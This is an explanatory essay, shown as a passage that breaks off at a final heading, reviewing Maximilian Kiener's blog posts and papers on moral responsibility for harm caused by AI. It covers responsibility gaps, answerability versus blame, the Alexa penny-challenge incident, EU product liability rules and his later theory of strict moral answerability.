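# Maximilian Kiener's Practical Ethics blog posts on artificial intelligence

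## What did Kiener write about AI on the blog, and what does he mean by responsibility?

Maximilian Kiener is a moral and legal philosopher who works on consent, responsibility and the ethics of artificial intelligence. He heads the Institute for Ethics in Technology at Hamburg University of Technology. In 2022, while still at Oxford, he wrote three posts about AI for *Practical Ethics*, a blog on which Oxford philosophers comment on the news. In two of them, he discusses moral responsibility and asks whether anyone has to answer for harm caused by an AI system if the people who built and used the system could neither foresee nor prevent the harm.

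Kiener studied philosophy and public law at Regensburg, then took a master's degree and, in 2019, a doctorate at Oxford, according to TU Hamburg's *Combining technology and ethics* (2023), which announced his junior professorship. His guest page for the philosophy podcast Plato's Cave, *Maximilian Kiener*, shows that he was already writing a book on responsibility and AI in February 2022. The book came out in October 2025. In it he argues that AI leaves too many people responsible, and rejects the common view that it leaves no one responsible, according to the Institute for Ethics in Technology's *News* page. He remains a research associate of Oxford's Uehiro Institute, according to the Institute for Ethics in Technology's *Team Profiles*. He has also advised the German Parliament, the European Commission and the House of Lords on AI, according to re:publica's 2026 speaker biography, *Maximilian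 Kiener*.

The blog aims at readers without a background in philosophy. The University of Oxford's *Practical Ethics Blog* page describes it as ethical analysis of news events and adds that the arguments are the authors' own. The posts are accordingly short, with few references, and it would be unfair to hold them to the standard of a journal article. Their arguments can still be good or bad. In order of appearance:

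- Kiener's *The ABC of Responsible AI* (early 2022) proposes three questions about responsibility that the public should settle before AI causes harm.
- "Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022" assesses three lectures by Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, on the partially intelligent systems already in use.
- Kiener (2022), in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era*, asks whether AI leaves no one responsible and whether that would matter. It dates from September and appeared first on another site, the Public Ethics Blog.

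The ABC post appears to date from the first months of 2022. Kiener calls an incident from late December 2021 recent, and a reader mentions both "partygate" and Ukraine in a comment.

The blog's author page, *Max Kiener*, lists only these three posts. A second listing, *Max Kiener's Posts*, adds two on COVID, one about masks and one about manipulating people into getting vaccinated, but neither concerns AI. All three AI posts appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and none deals with generative AI. Kiener's examples are autonomous cars, voice assistants, programs that select job applicants, and medical AI.

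### Three terms

A *responsibility gap* is a situation in which AI causes harm and no one is morally responsible for it, although someone seemingly should be. Kiener omits the last clause in both the September post and a later paper, *AI and Responsibility*. The clause is useful because harm for which no one is responsible isn't always a gap. When lightning kills someone, nobody calls it a responsibility gap, because nobody is looking for a culprit. At a May 2025 conference that the Institute for Ethics in Technology helped to organise, the Oxford philosopher David Storrs-Fox put the point in economic terms, saying that there can be a "blame demand" (blaming someone seems rational) without a "blame supply" (no one clearly deserves blame).

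Whether there is a gap depends on what responsibility means. It can mean *answerability*, which is owing others an explanation or justification of one's conduct, whether or not one deserves blame. It can also mean *blameworthiness*, which is deserving blame. Kiener thinks blameworthiness requires fault, that is, doing something harmful or wrong without justification or excuse.

Suppose an autonomous car hits a pedestrian, and the pedestrian's family asks the company's head of testing why the car was on the road. She owes them an answer. If her team had tested the car for months in exactly those conditions and nobody could have predicted the failure, she meets her obligation by explaining this, and no one should blame her. If the team knew that the sensors failed in rain and released the car anyway, she is blameworthy as well as answerable. In Kiener's account, the quality of the answer determines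 blame, so someone can be answerable before anyone knows whether they are to blame. An accident can therefore leave a gap in blameworthiness without leaving one in answerability.

Kiener uses "responsibility" slightly differently across the posts. In the ABC post he finds "the core idea" of responsibility in the word itself, which he spells "response-ability". This is a weak reason to prefer one theory over another, because a word's history does not settle what people owe each other. By September he treats answerability as one of at least two central ideas of responsibility, alongside liability to praise or blame.

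The two versions also differ in what answerability requires. In the ABC post, the answerable person may also have to apologise and perhaps make amends, whereas in September answerability is "at most" an obligation to explain. The September version is more useful because an apology usually concedes that one did something wrong, when the explanation was supposed to establish whether one did, and making amends raises the separate question of who pays.

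### What happened with Alexa

The ABC post opens with an incident Kiener takes from the BBC. A ten-year-old girl asked an Echo smart speaker for a challenge, and Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, replied with instructions to plug a phone charger halfway into the wall and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, was there, and the girl was not hurt. Kiener asks who would have been responsible if she had been. He names Amazon for creating Alexa, the parents for not watching their daughter, and the licensing authorities for letting Alexa onto the market.

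Alexa took the advice from a website. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* reproduces Livdahl's tweet of 26 December 2021 and Alexa's full reply, which begins "Here's something I found on the web" and names the site. According to The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge*, the site belonged to Our Community Now, a Colorado organisation that had called the challenge "stupid" and "disturbing" in its article and told readers not to attempt it. Alexa read out the description without the warning. Amazon said it had acted quickly to fix the error once it knew. The Independent explains that in such cases the company removes the question from the database of responses that Alexa can give.

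Kiener's post leaves out these details, which make the case awkward for him. He uses Alexa to show that people may know in principle that such systems go wrong but cannot know when, why, or how to guard against it. Here, journalists could explain fairly exactly why. The penny challenge had been circulating on TikTok and other social media for about a year, and Alexa had already drawn criticism for answers containing antisemitic conspiracy theories. Nobody at Amazon could have predicted this child and this web page, but they could have foreseen that a speaker that reads unvetted web pages aloud in family kitchens would sooner or later read out something dangerous. This looks like an ordinary design fault, and it barely raises the harder problem of systems whose workings no one can follow.

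His list of candidates leaves out the people who spread the challenge online, and it isn't obvious which licensing authority he has in mind for a smart speaker.

The case does, however, illustrate answerability better than Kiener's account suggests. In its statement, Amazon called the reply an error and promised improvements, but did not explain how the error came about. Mark Spoonauer, the editor in chief of Tom's Guide, was not satisfied. He asked how the advice had got through, what vetting, if any, Amazon applied to advice from third parties, and exactly what steps it had taken to correct the problem. These are requests for an explanation, and a person can make them without deciding that anybody at Amazon deserves punishment.

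### The argument from social sustainability

Kiener argues that people cannot use AI sustainably without clarity about responsibility. He starts from a general idea of sustainability as meeting the needs of today without frustrating the needs of tomorrow. The idea is familiar from discussions of the environment, but Kiener adds a social dimension. He thinks social structures should also serve people's interests now and still help people to live well, respect each other and enjoy peace later. He names polarisation, discrimination, inequality and injustice as the greatest threats to that, and some of the latest technologies tend to create or worsen them.

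Kiener presents responsibility, in the sense of answerability, as a remedy. He compares answerability to a conversation between those who caused harm and those who suffered it. To take part, people must respect each other as moral equals and recognise each other's standpoints and interests. He concludes that responsibility opposes discrimination because it demands equality, injustice because it demands mutual respect, and polarisation because it demands conversation. He grants that answerability is no "magic cure" and that there is more to do.

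Kiener says the conversation demands equality and respect, but it doesn't follow that it protects against discrimination and polarisation. A court demands honesty from its witnesses, but we would have to check whether they in fact become more honest. If Kiener means that people can have the conversation only when they already treat each other as equals, it will take place mostly where discrimination and polarisation are already mild. He may instead mean that people in such a conversation *ought* to treat each other as equals, which is plausible, but nothing follows about how they will behave. For example, a family facing Amazon's lawyers might come away with a lower opinion of the company.

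The claim could still be true, but it is empirical and Kiener offers no evidence for it. The post's only reference is to the BBC report about Alexa. Evidence might come from practices that already bring the two sides together, such as restorative justice, or hospitals that explain their errors to patients. But even good results there would concern only the participants, while polarisation is a condition of whole societies. After proposing his remedy, Kiener does not separately discuss inequality, the remaining threat on his list.

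There is a deeper problem, which better evidence would not fix. Early in the post Kiener asks on what grounds people should be responsible for harm they were unable to avert. The sustainability argument, if it worked, would show that it is *good* for someone to be answerable. It would not show that any particular person *is*. It might be very good for a grieving family if somebody explained the accident to them, and a passer-by who had nothing to do with it would still owe them no explanation. Kiener needs some fact about Amazon, or about the parents, that puts them under the obligation, and the post does not supply one. (His later work on strict moral answerability, which requires no fault, is an attempt to do so.)

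### The three questions

The practical proposal does not depend on any of this. Someone can think that people who cause harm owe an explanation simply because the victims are entitled to one, and go straight to asking how to organise it. Kiener suggests that the public discuss and determine three things, whose initials form the post's title.

Kiener first discusses *answerability*, saying that society should decide in advance who must explain what, and to whom. His example is what Amazon should be able to explain about Alexa, either to victims or to society at large. *Blame* covers the kind of answer people should expect, the standards for developers and users, the burden of proof, and the conditions under which an answerable person should face blame or legal punishment. *Compensation* concerns who pays when things go wrong, given that new technologies bring both great benefits and significant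 harms.

If the girl had touched the prongs, the questions of explanation, blame and payment would have been fairly easy to separate. Amazon would have owed the family an account of how Alexa chose its answer and why the warning was missing. Whether anyone at Amazon deserved blame would depend on that account, such as whether engineers had considered a filter for dangerous dares and why they had or hadn't built one. The burden of proof matters a great deal here, because the family would have had only Alexa's one reply as evidence, while Amazon would have had the records. Someone would also have had to pay the medical bills, possibly long before anybody had settled the question of blame, and possibly without anybody being to blame.

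This separation seems to me the most valuable thing in the post.

It counters the common assumption that a victim must find a culprit before getting an explanation or money. It also helps with opaque systems, because answerability concerns a person's conduct. A company can explain why it released a product, how it tested it and what it knew of the risks, even if no engineer can trace how the system arrived at a given output. That explanation may not satisfy a victim. Kiener doesn't say whether legislatures, courts or companies should settle the three questions, or what should happen when they disagree.

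The European Union has since set rules on proof and payment. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers must compensate people for injury and certain other damage caused by a defective product, whether or not the manufacturer was at fault. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. The legal duty to disclose resembles answerability but is narrower,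 because manufacturers owe it to a claimant in court and not to society at large. A case like Alexa's could still be hard to win, because under the directive's recitals information is not itself a product. An injured family would probably have to argue that the defect lay in how the speaker selected its answer, and not in the words it read out.

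## Does AI leave no one responsible, and would that matter?

In the September 2022 post, Kiener assumes that current AI systems cannot be morally responsible for what they do. He asks whether the people who build and use them can be, and argues that AI makes it hard to meet each of three conditions that philosophers have proposed for responsibility.

Many philosophers hold that people are responsible only for what they had meaningful control over. An AI system can run too fast, and in too complex a way, for anyone to step in. It may also be autonomous, which for Kiener means that it both works unattended and helps to shape its own rules through machine learning. And so many people help to develop and use AI that each has at most marginal control, which philosophers call the *problem of many hands*. The person who decides to use the system risks a bad outcome, but Kiener suggests that this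 alone may not make them responsible for it if the decision was justified and neither negligent nor reckless.

People are responsible only for what they could reasonably have foreseen. The best AI systems tend to be opaque. Kiener's example is Inception v3, a Google image-recognition model with over 20 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These systems process information so differently from people that even someone who traced every step might not find an explanation that made sense to a human. Kiener adds that the systems keep learning, so their code is "in constant flux".

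*Quality of will.* Some philosophers think people can be responsible for harm they neither controlled nor foresaw, if it reflects their character, judgment or regard for others. But an autonomous car may hit a pedestrian through bad luck, and then the accident reflects badly on no one.

These conditions belong to rival theories. Kiener argues that whichever theory is right, there could be accidents in which nobody meets its condition.

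### How good are the premises?

The claim about constant flux is too broad. Developers usually train a model and then release it with fixed parameters, which don't change until someone retrains it. Inception v3 is itself such a model. Matthias was more careful in *The responsibility gap* (2004), the paper that began the debate. He distinguished neural networks that are trained before use from systems that keep learning during use, and he said only of the latter that nobody can fully check what they have learned, because it always changes. A fixed model can still surprise people when it receives unfamiliar input, and companies release updates, but somebody decides to release each update, and that person has some control.

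Inception v3 was also small for a complex model, even in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion. The size of these models supports Kiener's argument if the worry is that nobody can inspect so many numbers. But size matters less than it seems to, because people can often foresee what a thing will do without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and they knew that it could make the stomach bleed.

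The reverse is also true. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, can say what many parts of a network respond to, which makes AI less opaque. But an engineer who knows which part of a network detects pedestrians may still not know when the car will fail to brake for one.

So a lot depends on how specific foresight has to be. Kiener says it is not enough to know that autonomous cars "sometimes hit people". Matthias likewise thinks statistical knowledge doesn't settle the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost optimally is no guarantee against errors. But a company can know more than that its cars sometimes hit people without knowing that a particular car will hit a particular pedestrian. It might know, for example, that its cars often fail to detect people in dark clothing at night. It can learn this from testing, without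 looking inside the network, and this is the sort of knowledge that makes releasing the cars blameworthy.

The problem of many hands is real, but it also arises in more conventional settings, and Königs (2022) sets it aside for that reason in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. Someone with a marginal share of control might still bear a small share of responsibility, and some people, such as whoever approves a release, have more than a marginal share of control.

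Accidents for which no one is to blame also happen without AI. A lorry driver who takes every care can still run over a child. If the autonomous car's accident leaves a responsibility gap and the lorry driver's doesn't, Kiener needs to explain the difference.

### What would be lost?

Kiener then asks why it would matter if no one were responsible, and treats blame and answerability separately. People may want to blame and punish someone after an accident, but perhaps they should overcome this desire. But blame can also help people defend the values they share. Kiener concludes that losing blame may not be so bad in some areas, though blame may still have value in others.

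If there were a gap in answerability, people would lose the conversation between equals that Kiener praised in the ABC post, and he thinks this could be a serious loss wherever such conversations matter. He commits to neither conclusion and never says whether gaps exist.

The post leaves a gap in its central argument because Kiener doesn't ask whether the three conditions, which are most plausible as conditions of blame, also apply to answerability. If a blameless head of testing still owes the pedestrian's family an explanation, Kiener has given little reason to expect the loss he takes most seriously. Some philosophers would disagree because they think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, which would leave nobody answerable for a purely unlucky accident. But Kiener had rejected that view in a paper he published two months earlier.

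### Do gaps exist, and are they bad?

Matthias thinks that responsibility gaps exist and are growing. He imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. That is a large exception, since most complaints about a harmful product concern the decision to sell it.

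In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon caused an atrocity that people would normally call a war crime. He considers the programmers and the commanding officer, among others. In his view, a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so weapons that leave nobody responsible are unethical.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects this argument's premise that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander may not control which target the weapon picks, but she can usually keep it off the battlefield. A possible reply in Kiener's post is that a justified decision to take a risk isn't enough to make her responsible. This seems right about blame but is less convincing about answerability, because the victims will want to know whether the decision was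 justified.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. According to Danaher's (2022) summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that there is no gap if people can trace the harm to a responsible human, and that if they cannot, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. The second claim needs more argument, because a demand for responsibility might be reasonable even if no one can meet it, just as creditors' claims on a bankrupt company are not mistaken merely because nobody can pay them.

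Königs is willing to grant that gaps may exist but asks when they would arise. Suppose an engineer builds and deploys a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to identify its risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. Gaps can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. But careful people are not normally to blame for accidents with ordinary machines either. Königs challenges believers in gaps to name conduct that would be blameworthy if it caused harm through a conventional machine but is blameless when the machine is autonomous.

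There may be no such conduct, but a better comparison is perhaps with the human driver an autonomous car replaces. A driver who kills someone by looking away from the road is to blame, but perhaps nobody is when well-tested software makes an equally bad mistake. Himmelreich builds this comparison into his definition of a gap, which exists only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that this depends on which human one imagines, since some drivers would have had an excuse. That makes the boundary of the gap vague, but there is still a gap. As software replaces drivers, fewer people will be to blame for deaths on the road, even if there are also fewer deaths.

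Königs thinks it would not be bad if AI left no one responsible. He argues that people would still have an incentive to be careful, because they could still be blamed for carelessness. Sparrow holds that killing enemies when no one is responsible for their deaths shows them disrespect. Königs replies that there are other ways to show respect, and that the best is to do everything possible to avoid killing civilians, which might even require autonomous weapons.

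Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), answers that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is. This adds little, because Königs had already said that if the word "gap" implies something problematic, he would say that there are no gaps. Champagne also argues that nobody can foresee and limit what a *truly* autonomous robot does, so nobody can be careless about it. But he means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and accepts that no such robots exist yet. He also says that people can refrain from releasing them, which suggests that releasing them could be careless.

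Königs leaves out answerability. He defines responsibility as being open to just praise or blame, and his argument about incentives concerns blame, compensation and punishment. Even if every company had excellent incentives, a victim's family could still find that nobody owes them an explanation.

Danaher goes further than Königs and welcomes some gaps. Moral choices can be tragic, meaning that every option leaves some obligation unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them, and may carry the guilt for years. Handing such choices to a computer program could spare people part of this burden, if they accept that sometimes no one will be responsible for the result. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile. His argument fits Kiener's suggestion that people could do without blame in some areas, but it gives less reason to do without answerability.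 The family of the patient who got no ventilator may be glad that no doctor has to carry the guilt, and still want the hospital to explain why it used the program and how the program ranked the patients.

Another possibility is to blame the machine. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that there is some reason to do so even if AI systems never deserve blame. Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. By condemning the car, pedestrians stand up for themselves and show others which norms they accept, much as people do when they condemn slaveholders who died long ago. Altehenger and Menges set retribution aside, partly because it is hard to see how blame could hurt a present-day system. They concede that blaming the car might distract attention from the designer or the company, and that this can outweigh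 the reason to blame it.

In Altehenger and Menges's own example, pedestrians could probably make the same protest to a person instead of the car. Somebody at the company gave the car its priorities or failed to check them, and that person can change the car. Where no human is at fault, blaming the machine may give some relief, but it cannot replace having someone who can answer for what happened. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current systems can explain or justify what they did.

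### Can people make themselves answerable?

In his July 2022 paper *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and asks whether people can close them simply by saying that they take responsibility. This would be a *normative power*, an ability to change what people owe each other just by communicating the intention to do so, as people do when they consent or promise.

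Champagne had proposed something similar with Ryan Tonkens in 2015. They argue that a high-ranking commander should have to agree in advance, as a condition of the job, to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command. They compare this to a patient accepting the risks of an operation by consenting to it.

Kiener's main objection is that the commander's volunteering for blame makes no difference, whether or not she was at fault. If she was not, blame is out of place, and she cannot make it fitting by volunteering, just as nobody becomes a fitting object of hatred by declaring themselves one. If she was, she deserves blame anyway. The objection is convincing as long as blame requires fault, which most theories of blame accept.

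Champagne and Tonkens could appeal to *strict liability*, which allows some criminal convictions without proof of fault. Kiener replies that it mostly covers minor offences that carry little stigma, whereas the commander would be convicted of war crimes. Strict liability also tends to fall on those who profit most from a risky activity, and she is not obviously one of them. Her consent would make this fairer only if she had a real choice about what to accept in each case. But the more choice she has, the more often she will decline, leaving the responsibility gap open.

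Kiener proposes that people take on answerability instead of blame, and that they be able to do so before or after the harm. His first argument starts from the philosopher David Owens's account of promising. Owens thinks promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do. If a friend promises to help you move house, you can hold her to it or let her off. She also has an interest in being able to give you this control.

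According to Kiener, victims have a similar *answerability interest*. They want someone to *owe* them an explanation, not just give one, because this marks what happened as a matter between people rather than as damage for an insurer to process. They also want to be able to release that person from the obligation, which gives them an active part in what follows. Those who helped cause the harm have an interest in being able to offer victims this. Kiener argues that if such interests support a power to promise, they also support a power to take answerability.

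The second argument uses contractualism, the view that correct moral principles are those that no one could reasonably reject. Gary Watson argued that no one could reasonably reject a principle that lets people bind themselves by promising, and Kiener says the same of a principle that lets people take answerability. This argument overlaps with the first, because the reasons against rejecting the principle are again the interests of victims and of those who respond to them. But someone who rejects Owens's theory can use it to reach Kiener's conclusion.

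Kiener limits the power to people involved in developing or using the system. A stranger who claimed responsibility for a crash would puzzle or insult the victims, and might divert attention from people with more to explain. The power is worth more the closer a person was to the harm and the more their contribution mattered. A car's user is usually closer to the accident, while the engineers may have contributed more to it.

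Kiener considers the objection that all this is unnecessary, because the victims' interests already create the duties. He answers that wanting someone to have a duty does not give them one. For example, he has no duty to paint his neighbour's house, however much the neighbour would like him to have one. Interests can create a power even though they cannot create a duty, because a power burdens only those who use it, while a duty would burden people who never agreed to it.

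The harder version of the objection appeals to the victims' need for an actual explanation. If someone can meet a serious need with little sacrifice, perhaps she has a duty to do so. Kiener replies that such duties are usually too general for a particular victim to demand help from a particular person. He adds that they could never include a duty to apologise, since an apology implies responsibility. Even where a duty exists, taking answerability can make it more definite and let the victims know whom to turn to. A promise can do the same between friends who would have helped each other anyway.

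The appeal to apology raises a problem for Kiener. Someone who apologises admits that she *was* responsible for the harm, and a later declaration doesn't change whether she was. If she is only taking on new obligations to explain and follow up, she could do that with an ordinary promise. Kiener would presumably reply that the victims want her to answer for the harm, not just to offer them a service. But it remains unclear how declaring herself responsible could make her answerable for the harm if the facts did not.

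Kiener admits that the power has limits. It can close a gap in answerability but not a gap in blame, and because people are free not to use it, it may go unused. He thinks they often have reason to use it, because doing so can be generous and acknowledges the effect they had on someone's life. It may even be obligatory when the harm is severe and no one else can step forward. Still, a company's lawyers are likely to advise it to say nothing.

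He therefore borrows an idea from Champagne and Tonkens and suggests that certain jobs could require people to take answerability in advance. He thinks the objections to the commander's strict liability no longer apply, since these people would owe an explanation but would not face punishment. The objections still apply a little, because a commander who has to explain in public why her weapons killed civilians will suffer some stigma, however good her explanation. The declaration also matters less the more firmly a job requires it. If a head of testing cannot keep her post without answering for the cars, the post makes her answerable, and her only choice was whether to take it.

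## Why did Kiener come to argue that many people are responsible?

The example of the lorry driver who takes every care and still runs over a child comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams thought the driver would feel worse than any bystander because he himself killed the child, and called this feeling *agent-regret*. On the usual reading, which Sussman (2014) gives in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, people feel agent-regret about bad results that they caused but are not morally responsible for.

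Kiener now thinks the driver *is* morally responsible for the death, even though the driver did nothing wrong. In 2022, he had assumed for the sake of argument in the July paper that AI sometimes creates responsibility gaps, and had left the question open in the September post. But if a blameless driver can be responsible, a blameless engineer can be too, so an accident that nobody could have foreseen need not leave a gap.

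Kiener (2023) announced this conclusion in the abstract of a talk in December 2023. He published the underlying theory as "Strict Moral Answerability" (2024) in *Ethics*. He then applied it to AI in "AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance", which appeared online in September 2024 and in print in 2025.

### The Lorry Driver Paradox

Kiener presents Williams's case as a paradox, made up of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. His exact wording may differ, but the conflict is roughly this:

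- The driver is not morally responsible for the child's death, because he was not at fault.
- The driver owes the family something more than a bystander's sympathy, such as an explanation or an apology.
- People owe that sort of response only for what they are morally responsible for.

This reconstruction fits the three solutions in an early table of contents for Kiener's book. The driver might make himself responsible by declaring that he is, he might be answerable without being at fault, or he might owe an apology without being responsible. Kiener prefers the second solution, so he rejects the claim that the driver is not responsible.

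His theory gives a sufficient condition for moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it (the *causation clause*) and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm (the *obligation clause*). The condition doesn't include fault, foresight or control. The driver meets it because he hit the child and because everyone who drives has an obligation to prevent accidents. He is answerable even though he completely fulfilled that obligation.

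Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. He credits the legal philosopher Antony Duff with the idea that answerability can be strict. Adams (2014) had also offered a limited defence of responsibility for outcomes without fault.

The driver's obligation can be quite small. He should say how the accident happened from his side, assure the family that he was careful, and acknowledge his part in it. If everyone knows he was not at fault, a sentence or two may be enough. The family is entitled to hear it from him even if they already know all the facts. This differs from the September post, in which answerability was at most an obligation to explain. An explanation that tells the family nothing new is a form of acknowledgement, and Kiener now says that an apology can sometimes suffice.

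Neither strict answerability nor strict liability requires fault. Evidence of care makes no difference to strict liability, but a strictly answerable person who shows that she took care has given a good answer and escapes blame.

Kiener disagrees more fundamentally with David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, who thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. An outcome reflects their judgment if, looking back, they stand by their reasons for acting or have grounds to decide differently in future. The driver had no reason to hit a child and has nothing to correct, so Shoemaker says he isn't answerable. Kiener instead bases answerability on a causal link between the outcome and what the driver did.

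### The next best thing

Since most philosophers do not recognise strict answerability, Kiener needs an argument for it. He starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't "evaporate" when someone fails to act on it, but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a father who had reason to take his children to the beach today but didn't should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise.

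The difficulty is that the driver did act on his reasons, since he had to take care and did. Kiener answers that the driver still failed in another way, because he took precautions to avoid hitting anyone and hit someone. Kiener then asks what the next best thing would be. The driver mustn't dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. That would be callous, and the disrespect would add what philosophers call *expressive harm* to the harm the family has already suffered. By answering to the family, he recognises that the accident has connected him to them and given them a claim on him. Kiener says this argument is not conclusive, but he offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do.

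It isn't clear that Gardner's principle supports this. If the driver's obligation was to take care, he met it, so there is no failure for a next best thing to make up for. If his obligation was not to kill anyone, he failed to meet it, but then the obligation to *guard* against harm plays no part in the argument. Kiener could reply that precautions matter only because of the deaths they might prevent, so a driver who took them all still has something to make up for when a death occurs. That seems plausible for a driver.

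It is harder to explain why we should call the driver's obligation responsibility. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* proposes looking for ways to respond to people who faultlessly do harm without blaming them, starting from how people understand themselves as having done particular things. The driver's special connection to the death would then simply be that he killed the child. Someone could agree with Kiener about everything the driver should say to the family and still deny that he is morally responsible. The word matters little in the lorry driver's case, but it matters a lot for AI because Kiener uses it to deny that there is a responsibility gap.

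Unlike the ABC post, the argument gives a reason why a particular person owes the answer. In a chapter on the varieties of answerability, Kiener (2023) says that answerability depends on a connection between conduct and agency, not on the good that explanations do. The lorry driver has such a connection, unlike a passer-by.

### Carol and Dan

A lorry has one driver, but an autonomous vehicle involves engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users. Kiener tests whether his condition still works by imagining three accidents with Carol, who engineers a self-driving vehicle, and Dan, who uses it.

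In one case, an anomaly in Carol's system makes the vehicle accelerate, and so do the settings Dan has chosen. Either would have been enough to cause the crash. Carol had tested the system rigorously and Dan did not know what his settings could do, so neither is to blame. Kiener still holds each of them answerable for the whole crash. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denied that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices for everyone when more people share it.

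In another case, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the vehicle speed up. If it hadn't, a malfunction in Carol's backup safety system would have. Kiener says only Dan is answerable for the crash, because Carol's system didn't cause it.

This is less clear than he suggests. Carol designed the backup to step in when other systems failed, and Dan's settings had just failed, so the family might well ask why the backup did not slow the vehicle down. Kiener sets aside responsibility for omissions, which is a serious limitation for a theory about AI accidents, since these often involve a test that nobody ran or a warning that nobody added.

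In the remaining accident, Carol's software speeds the vehicle up when the road is clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet surfaces. On a foggy day the vehicle accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks this is the most common pattern with AI, and he holds both Carol and Dan answerable.

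Kiener disagrees with the philosopher Sara Bernstein, who argues that people are responsible only for the part of an outcome that they cause. He replies that partly causing an outcome is different from causing part of it. If two assassins' bullets are jointly fatal, the death can't be divided so that each assassin is responsible for half.

Kiener accepts Bernstein's conclusion that responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, but its implications depend on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol and Dan each contribute less when the crash needs both of them than when either alone would have been enough. If it means making a difference, they each contribute more, because removing either one would have prevented the crash. Kiener avoids choosing between these accounts by saying that a person either is or isn't answerable. A larger contribution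 can only strengthen the obligation to answer or make it appropriate to ask that person first.

The people in the example are also less clearly innocent than Kiener's argument requires. Dan trusted the vehicle to cope with the tyres' poor grip, so he didn't worry about it, and Carol's team should perhaps have caught the problem with fog during testing. If they were careless, ordinary blameworthiness explains why they owe an answer, and strict answerability isn't needed.

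*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a single test of causation that gives Kiener's verdicts in all three accidents. Something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together enough to produce the outcome. Carol's anomaly and Dan's settings belong to separate sets where either alone was enough for the crash, and to the same set where the crash needed both. The malfunction in Carol's backup never happened, so it belongs to no such set.

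### From many hands to abundance

In the September post, Kiener treated the number of people involved as a reason to think that nobody is responsible, since each has only marginal control. He now counts every additional contributor as one more person who is answerable, and calls the result *responsibility abundance*. He now requires causal contribution, which can be tiny, instead of control, though his view of how companies build AI hasn't changed. Because he has also dropped the requirement of foresight, the opacity of AI systems is no longer an excuse.

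Others also doubt that AI creates a special responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, denies that autonomous AI causes one, and *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the supposed gap to the problem of many hands or of collective agency. Kiener goes further and claims that there is too much responsibility.

This depends on who has an obligation to guard against harm. Kiener simply assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it. People also have obligations specific to their roles. For example, testers should try unusual scenarios, and users should stay alert. But because everyone shares the general obligation, the obligation clause excludes hardly anyone involved.

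A contractor might have spent one afternoon outlining pedestrians in photographs used to train the car. She helped to develop it, and her outlines had a tiny effect on how it drives. If they also contributed to a fatal crash, she is answerable for the death in the same yes-or-no sense as the head of testing. All she could tell the family is that she outlined pedestrians as instructed. Kiener says that everyone in the causal chain can fittingly feel agent-regret and would show disrespect by walking away, but that is hard to believe of her. An obligation this general does make answerability worth too little, because she would owe the family an answer that is of no use to them.

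Kiener could avoid this by relying only on the obligations that come with people's roles. Someone would then be answerable if the harm resulted from the kind of failure her role required her to guard against. After the crash in the fog, this would include Carol, whoever tested the car in bad weather, and Dan, but not the contractor. These people could still be answerable without being at fault, and there would usually be several of them, but "abundance" would be an exaggeration.

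Porter and colleagues are more cautious about inferring responsibility from duties. In the preprint of their article, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), they warn that finding out who had a duty does not settle who is morally accountable. They use "accountable" to mean open to moral sanction, so Kiener can agree with them. But a contractor whom strangers publicly ask to account for a death may not notice the difference between being asked to answer for it and being sanctioned.

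### Whom should the victims ask?

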